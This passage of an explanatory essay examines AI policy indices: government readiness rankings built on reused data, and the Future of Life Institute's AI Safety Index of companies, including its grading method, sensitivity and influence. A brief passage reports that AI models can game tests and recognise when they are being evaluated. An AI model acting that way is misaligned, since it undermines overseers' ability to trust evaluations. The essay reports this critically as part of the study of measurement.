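His remedy is an "adaptive" index. It would assess every country on common foundations such as infrastructure, and each country would then choose further tracks to suit its priorities, such as innovation or social resilience. This would suit poorer countries better, but governments could choose the tracks that make them look good, and the results would be harder to compare.

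### Old data under a new name

Indices can produce different rankings and still be based on the same idea of what AI policy is for. Erkkilä (2023) argued this in *Global indicators and AI policy*, the main scholarly application of indicator theory to AI rankings. He studied four established indices of competitiveness, innovation, talent and human capital, and three new AI indices from Oxford Insights, Tortoise and the Oliver Wyman Forum, the last of which ranks cities. He also drew a network showing which organisations supplied data to each index and how much they supplied.

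The new rankings depended heavily on established suppliers of indicators. Oxford Insights took 26 per cent of its data from UN organisations, 16 per cent from the Portulans Institute, which helps produce a talent ranking, and 12 per cent from the World Economic Forum, which runs the best-known competitiveness ranking. Only three of its 42 measures at the time were specific to AI: whether a country had an AI strategy, how many AI start-ups worth over a billion dollars it had, and how many AI papers its researchers published. The city ranking had no AI-specific measures, but used data from the World Bank's Doing Business ranking.

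This is the data inertia Merry described, and Erkkilä argues that reusing old data also carries over old ideas. A government that reads these rankings will see AI policy as a contest for talent, investment and open data, with ethics and regulation as minor concerns. In the city ranking, for example, "diversity" largely meant how readily a country admitted highly skilled immigrants.

One episode supports him particularly well. In 2020 Oxford Insights tested a separate index of responsible AI use in 34 countries, and some leaders of its main ranking, including the United States and Britain, did poorly. The company left this index out of its 2021 edition and planned to publish it separately. It had explained that the relevant values were hard to quantify and that global data were scarce. Those are fair reasons, but the 2021 edition then presented the main ranking without a measure on which some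 of its leaders had done poorly.

The Tortoise index was a partial exception. Much of its data was new because it took 72 per cent from companies, including counts of AI engineers on LinkedIn. Erkkilä still found the familiar emphasis on talent and innovation.

His findings only partly fit the latest editions. The Swiss business school IMD has turned its digital competitiveness ranking into the *World Digital and AI Ranking 2026*, much as he would expect. But Oxford Insights now gives governance and resilience two of its six pillars, and the OECD has introduced an index with 28 AI-specific measures to track how far countries follow its recommendation on AI. Reused data are less dominant than they were, though competition for talent is still a large part of many rankings.

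Erkkilä studied the rankings and their reports but did not test whether governments adopted the same outlook. He notes that national AI strategies stressed ethics even when the rankings barely measured it, so governments evidently got some of their ideas elsewhere.

### Do governments chase the ranks?

Some governments openly aim for a better rank. According to Levy Yeyati, Saudi Arabia's 2024 strategy for data and AI aims for a place among the top 15 countries in AI and the top 10 in the Open Data Index. Its sovereign wealth fund has since launched Humain, a company meant to build everything from AI infrastructure to applications, and the country came 15th in the corrected Oxford Insights ranking. This doesn't show that the ranking goals led to the investment in Humain, since an oil exporter has other reasons to build a technology industry.

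The evidence for the other cases is weaker. Levy Yeyati writes that the United Arab Emirates set up AI ministries and recruited foreign talent partly to climb innovation rankings, and that perceived gaps in readiness helped motivate the European Union's AI Act, but he tests neither claim. He also cites what he calls anecdotal evidence that several Latin American governments published AI strategies, often in English and even with negligible budgets, to become more visible in indices such as Oxford Insights'.

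If so, that would be a clear case of Goodhart's law, because the index producers count strategy documents. Iida and colleagues found that many places still lacked dedicated funding for AI, but that could equally happen when a poor government writes a sincere plan it can't afford. Brazil and Chile don't fit easily with the theory that indices steer governments. By Levy Yeyati's own account, both invested in ethics and rights although this did little for their ranks.

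None of this evidence is as good as Kelley and Simmons's comparison of countries inside and outside the trafficking report. Such a comparison is difficult now that Oxford Insights ranks almost every country, 195 in all. The 2025 redesign of its index may offer another test. If governments are trying to raise their rank, they should now move faster on things Oxford Insights has begun to count than on similar things it ignores.

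The producers can reasonably defend their indices. A free ranking with separate pillar scores helps a small ministry identify weaknesses. Iida and colleagues found, for instance, that 13 countries in sub-Saharan Africa had promised in their strategies to monitor the risks of AI, but only four had a detailed method for assessing them. An official can act on that finding whatever the country's rank, and a low rank may help persuade a reluctant finance minister. Iida and colleagues also call their framework normative and explain how they think government action leads to public benefit, so critics can read much of the theory embedded in it.

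Oxford Insights advises governments on technology and also invites them to submit evidence for its AI readiness index. This resembles the World Bank's conflict of interest over Doing Business. It is a good reason for outside audits, though it is not evidence of favouritism.

### A rival built on human rights

The second edition of the *Global Index on Responsible AI* (Adeleke, Adams and colleagues, 2026) assesses how well prepared countries are by a different standard, which draws on human rights law and UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics. Researchers in 135 countries and jurisdictions looked for laws, government programmes and civil society work on subjects such as children's rights, labour protection and redress for people harmed by AI. Norway came first, and the United States, which came first in the Oxford Insights ranking, came 27th.

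Government policy makes up 60 per cent of the score, general conditions such as the rule of law 30 per cent, and the work of civil society organisations 10 per cent. These weights come from the first edition, when members of the core team each divided 100 points among its components. The team assumes that government action is the main driver of responsible AI, and it gives civil society a low weight partly because the data are uneven.

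The index also penalises governments that use AI in unacceptable ways, such as social scoring or abusive biometric surveillance. Researchers look for documented cases in seven categories. One case multiplies the final score by 0.96, and four or more multiply it by 0.90. A government with a score of 60 would keep 54 points even if researchers found abuses in all seven categories. Adeleke and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence has to be public, so a government that silences journalists and campaigners may escape the penalty altogether.

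Adeleke and colleagues are unusually frank about uncertainty. They recalculated the ranking with different weights and scales and published a range for each country. India ranks 46th, with a range of 37th to 55th, and China ranks 42nd, with a range of 40th to 72nd. These ranges are too narrow because they leave out the methods that changed countries' ranks most, such as geometric averaging, which sharply lowers a country's overall score if one component is very low. Because the method changed between their two editions, they don't compare overall scores, only evidence that they can match across both.

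Another way to contest rankings is to assess countries without ranking them. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) examines how prepared 24 countries are to govern the most advanced AI and warns readers not to treat the results as a ranking. It focuses on safeguards missing across the group. For example, fewer than 30 per cent of the countries had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and near misses. Without a ranking, governments have no position to try to improve, but they also avoid the public pressure that a bad rank brings.

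## What do safety scorecards measure, and how do they steer AI companies?

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is a prominent safety scorecard that is unusually open about its purpose. The institute (FLI), a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, worries that competition rewards profit over safety, and it publishes grades for AI companies to create "reputational pressure to meet higher standards". FLI can't regulate the companies or withhold aid from them, so its index is a good test of how much grades alone can influence them.

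FLI published the first edition in November 2024. The fourth came out in July 2026 and was still the latest listed on the institute's home page at the start of December.

### From evidence to grades

The 2026 edition of the Future of Life Institute (FLI) safety scorecard covers nine companies. FLI chose them mainly for the capability of their models, but it also wanted at least one each from North America, Europe and Asia. Its staff collected evidence until 3 June from company documents, research papers, news reports and benchmark results. They also emailed the companies a survey, which Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered. FLI sorted the evidence and survey answers under 37 items, which it calls "indicators", in six domains.

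| Domain | Items | An example of what it covers | Best grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 6 | Whether outsiders test a model before its release | C+ |
| Current harms | 9 | Results on safety benchmarks | B- |
| Safety frameworks | 4 | Whether set danger levels trigger set safeguards | B- |
| Existential safety | 4 | Plans for controlling future, more capable systems | D+ |
| Governance and accountability | 4 | Protection for whistleblowers | B |
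| Information sharing | 10 | Whether the company publishes the rules its models should follow | B+ |

Seven reviewers, six of them academics and one the head of an advocacy group, then gave each company a letter grade in the domains they knew best. Each reviewer decided which items mattered most. FLI turned the letters into numbers on the American college scale (A is 4.0, B is 3.0, B- is 2.7, C+ is 2.3, C is 2.0 and F is 0). It averaged the reviewers' grades within each domain and averaged the six domains with equal weight.

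Because the domains count equally, an item tends to count for more in a domain with fewer items. If reviewers gave every item in a domain equal weight, each of the four items on existential safety would make up about 4.2 per cent of the total, and each of the ten on information sharing about 1.7 per cent.

The scores below also include the editions of July 2025 and December 2025.

| Company | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 | Latest grade |
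|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.67 | 2.66 | C+ |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.31 | 2.28 | C |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.08 | 2.01 | C |
| Meta | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.32 | D+ |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | 0.62 | 1.12 | 0.88 | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | 0.98 | 0.87 | D- |
| xAI | 1.23 | 1.17 | 0.65 | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.37 | 1.02 | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | – | – | 0.33 | F |

The top three have kept their order throughout, but scores lower down are much less steady. DeepSeek's score nearly tripled in under five months and then fell by more than half. Its practices may have changed that fast, but FLI also changed its list of items between editions, so the swings are hard to interpret.

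### How firm are the grades?

A company earns a letter grade when its score reaches that grade's minimum. Anthropic's 2.66 is a C+ because B- starts at 2.7. OpenAI's 2.28 is below the 2.3 needed for a C+, so its grade in the results table is a C, although the grade is still given as C+ in the text above it. OpenAI scored 2.31 in December, a C+, so the downward arrow in the table reflects a drop of 0.03 points.

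One reviewer can cause a difference of that size. If all seven reviewers grade a domain and one changes a company's C to a B, the domain score rises by a seventh of a point and the overall score by a sixth of that, or about 0.024. If only four grade the domain, the overall score rises by about 0.042.

Z.ai ranks above Alibaba Cloud by 0.01, even though its letter grades are slightly worse. The two have the same letter in five domains, but in the sixth, governance, Z.ai has an F and Alibaba Cloud a D-. This can happen because each letter covers a range of scores, and an F covers everything from 0 to just under 0.7. FLI keeps the reviewers' individual grades confidential and publishes no measure of how much they disagreed, so readers can't tell whether the panel saw any difference between the two companies. The Global Index on Responsible AI, by contrast, gives a range for each country's rank.

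The order at the top is firmer. Suppose existential safety made up half the total and each other domain a tenth. The report gives letters for the domains, so a rough calculation can use the lowest score that earns each letter. For Anthropic this gives

0.5 × 1.3 + 0.1 × (2.3 + 2.7 + 2.7 + 3.0 + 3.3) = 2.05.

With equal weights, the same method gives Anthropic 2.55, so the change in weights lowers its score by half a point. OpenAI falls from 2.10 to 1.78 and Google DeepMind from 1.95 to 1.57, and all three keep their places. These figures are approximate and somewhat too low. For instance, the calculation uses 2.3 for OpenAI's risk assessment score, which was actually 2.54 according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Tops 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). Anthropic leads in every domain except risk assessment, so most sensible weights would leave it first, and the choice of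 weights matters more for its score than for its rank.

### What FLI counts as safe

The separate domain for existential safety is the clearest sign that the index embeds a theory of which AI risks matter most. FLI acknowledges that leading governance frameworks don't explicitly address existential safety, but it included the domain because prominent researchers consider planning for such risks urgent. Someone who considered job losses or discrimination the main danger would design a different index, which might rank the companies differently.

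Two odder items on information sharing record whether a company answered FLI's own survey and whether it endorsed the Superintelligence Statement of October 2025. The statement is an open letter that calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. FLI justifies the second item by saying that an endorsement publicly commits a company to restraint. But a company could test its models carefully and still think a ban unwise, so this item rewards a political position.

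The two items would make up about 3.3 per cent of the total if reviewers weighted everything evenly. That is too little to account for Anthropic's large lead over Mistral, but it could easily account for Z.ai's lead of 0.01 over Alibaba Cloud, because Z.ai answered the survey and its chief executive signed the statement, while Alibaba Cloud did neither.

The survey probably matters more as a source of evidence for the other domains. The five companies that answered it hold the top five places. Careful companies may be more willing to answer, or answering may give reviewers more to credit. xAI, which had answered in earlier editions, didn't answer this time and fell from fourth to seventh. Its fall can't be confidently attributed to the missing answers, because the reviewers also criticised xAI over reports that its chatbot Grok had mass-produced sexual images of children.

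Mistral complained in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) that the index penalises open models, which customers can download, modify and fit with their own safety controls. The complaint is fair for at least one item, which covers whether a company stops customers from removing safeguards by retraining the model. This is very hard to prevent once people have their own copy. But openness doesn't explain the whole ranking. Krishan (2026), in *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*, notes that xAI, which he classes as a closed lab, scored about the same as DeepSeek, an open one. Mistral could also publish a safety framework while keeping its models open, but it has not done so.

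The index also relies heavily on voluntary promises and disclosures, which are more common among American companies than Chinese ones. FLI tries to correct for this by giving reviewers a summary of the Chinese laws, standards and drafts relevant to each domain. But one item covers reports to a G7 scheme, and the only entry on the evidence sheet for the three Chinese companies is that they are not based in a G7 country.

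### The case for the index

FLI publishes about 85 pages of evidence, with the companies side by side, so critics can check much of what the reviewers saw. For example, OpenAI defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, while xAI's definition of a catastrophic event starts at more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. xAI's threshold is far stricter, but its framework received a D and OpenAI's a C+, partly because xAI names nobody with the authority to act when a model crosses a threshold. Readers who disagree with the reviewers' priorities can use the same evidence to reach a different conclusion.

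The reviewers also grade against absolute standards, so every company could in principle earn an A. A company that does nothing new shouldn't lose marks because a competitor has improved. In some readiness indices, a country can lose marks this way.

FLI also acknowledges that it can't verify what companies report and has to assume they are telling the truth, and that poor disclosure is hard to tell from poor practice. The reviewers faced this second problem when they graded governance at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, all of which got an F. Some reviewers found "not much to evaluate", while others pointed out that nobody had reported retaliation against whistleblowers there.

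The AI Pluralism Index, another scorecard, reports missing evidence separately. Suppose a company could earn ten points, and researchers find evidence for four, find that it fails on two, and find nothing about the other four. Its true score is between four and eight, and a scorecard could report that range. FLI might reply that counting silence as failure gives companies a reason to disclose more. This is a fair defence of its index as a way to put pressure on companies, but counting silence as failure also makes an F less reliable as a description of a company. A buyer or official who sees only the letter grade also never reads the index's stated limits, which is an example of uncertainty absorption.

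### Have the grades changed anything?

Most companies have said little in public. After the December 2025 edition, a Google DeepMind spokesperson told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the company would keep innovating on safety "at pace with capabilities". xAI sent what seemed to be an automated reply, "Legacy media lies", and the other six companies did not immediately respond.

Max Tegmark, who chairs FLI, told Axios that the survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions" at the companies. As evidence, he said that more than half of them now take part, after showing almost no interest at first. Participation did rise, but it has stopped growing. FLI had already announced five participants the previous December, according to *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025). Taking part also earns credit in the index, so it is weak evidence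 of greater concern for safety.

Meta is the best candidate for a company that improved after a low grade. It had a D in December 2025, published a more detailed safety framework in April 2026 and rose to a D+ in July. But Meta had also reshuffled its leadership, and FLI notes that several companies expanded their frameworks as American and European legal deadlines approached. The scorecard covers only nine companies, including all the leading developers, so there is no comparable ungraded group to show what Meta would have done without a grade.

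Evidence against a strong effect is easier to find. FLI reports that the four highest-ranked companies in the index, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause if their systems approached certain danger levels. Sabina Nong, who led FLI's evidence-gathering, told Krishan that Anthropic had promised to pause unilaterally if its models crossed certain thresholds, but now promises only to consider pausing if competitors do the same. OpenAI added similar conditions, while Google DeepMind and Meta "voided those commitments entirely".

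The grades barely reflected the retreat. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's change had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", yet Anthropic's grade for its safety framework rose from a C+ in the December 2025 edition to a B- in July 2026. The reviewers praised the framework for its detail, but a framework can become more detailed while promising less. Averaging can also hide the fact that a reader most needs to know. Anthropic's B- for current harms was the best grade in that domain, although the panel criticised its "questionable military engagements", including a reported link to a strike on a school in Iran.

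Companies might reasonably defend conditional pledges on the grounds that if the most careful developer stops alone, a less careful one may take the lead. Tegmark accepts much of this argument. He told Krishan that companies feel trapped in a race and that only binding standards for everyone can ultimately work. The panel nevertheless wants each company to keep its promise whatever competitors do, partly because if every company makes its pledge conditional, there may never be a pause. If Tegmark is right about the race, bad grades will not be enough to make a company stop, because stopping would hurt it more than a bad grade does.

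Grades could still influence companies through other people. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) presented the results to business readers as raising questions about vendors, but warned that the scores don't certify how safely any particular model performs. FLI also wants regulators to use its work and asks them for suggestions. A low grade could hurt a company more if a buyer cancels a contract, an investor asks questions or a lawmaker cites the weakened pledges. The World Bank's rankings gained influence in roughly this way, whereas the Aid Transparency Index apparently influenced donors with far less leverage. However, aid donors could improve their grade by publishing data, which is a much smaller sacrifice than delaying a product in a race.

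### Scorecards that share evidence

Other scorecards are narrower. SaferAI, a nonprofit specialising in risk management, rates companies' published safety frameworks, and Stanford University's Foundation Model Transparency Index measures only how much developers disclose. A company that is very open about poor safety practices could therefore do better on Stanford's index than on FLI's.

Agreement among scorecards is less reassuring than it seems because some of them share sources. For its safety frameworks domain, FLI uses SaferAI's items and draws on SaferAI's evidence, though FLI's own reviewers decide the grades. FLI also borrows a list of technical safety research from AI Lab Watch, a website run by Zach Stein-Perlman. This saves work and spares companies from answering the same questions repeatedly. But if SaferAI overlooks or misreads something, the error can pass into FLI's index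 and look like independent confirmation.

### Several measures, with expiry dates

Urs Gasser, Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Fabienne Marco propose a more general reform in *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026). The trap is Goodhart's law, which they argue AI makes worse. Teachers have to work out how to teach to a test, but an AI model can adapt to one during training without anybody planning it, and some models can recognise when someone is testing them. This matters for FLI's index because four of its nine items on current harms are safety benchmark results. FLI itself describes good benchmark results as a minimum.

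One of their remedies is to replace a single score with several measures that constrain one another, since a model or company can improve in one respect while getting worse in another. FLI could do this now by dropping the overall grade and keeping the six domain grades. Readers would then notice sooner that the best companies get a D+ for existential safety. But when the World Bank split up its business ranking, governments still tried to raise their scores on the parts. Journalists could also still report that Anthropic came first in five of the six domains.

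The six grades may also be less independent than they look. The same three companies take the top three places in every domain. They may be better at everything, or a reviewer's general opinion of a company may affect every grade that reviewer gives. The panel's members also share many concerns about advanced AI, as Axios points out. Gasser and colleagues recommend using evaluators with different incentives, which would help more here than adding domains graded by the same people. Publishing the spread of the reviewers' grades would be easier.

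They also propose giving each measure an expiry date, so that it would lapse unless somebody showed that it still tracked what it was meant to track. Warning signs include a sudden rush of top scores, shrinking differences between the leaders, and better test results without better results in the real world. On FLI's list, the obvious candidates for expiry are the benchmarks and the item for signing the safety commitments made at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. Signatories agreed to publish a safety framework, but Mistral and Z.ai signed and still haven't published one, so a signature shows little. The item for human uplift trials, which test how much a model helps people to cause harm, would stay on the list after a review, because no company ran one for the flagship models that FLI assessed.

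However, replacing many expired items at once would keep readers from following each company over time, which is why FLI carried 35 of its 37 items over from the previous edition. Companies could also blame a bad grade on the new method. FLI could grade companies on both the old and new items for one edition to show how much of any change in grades came from the companies themselves.
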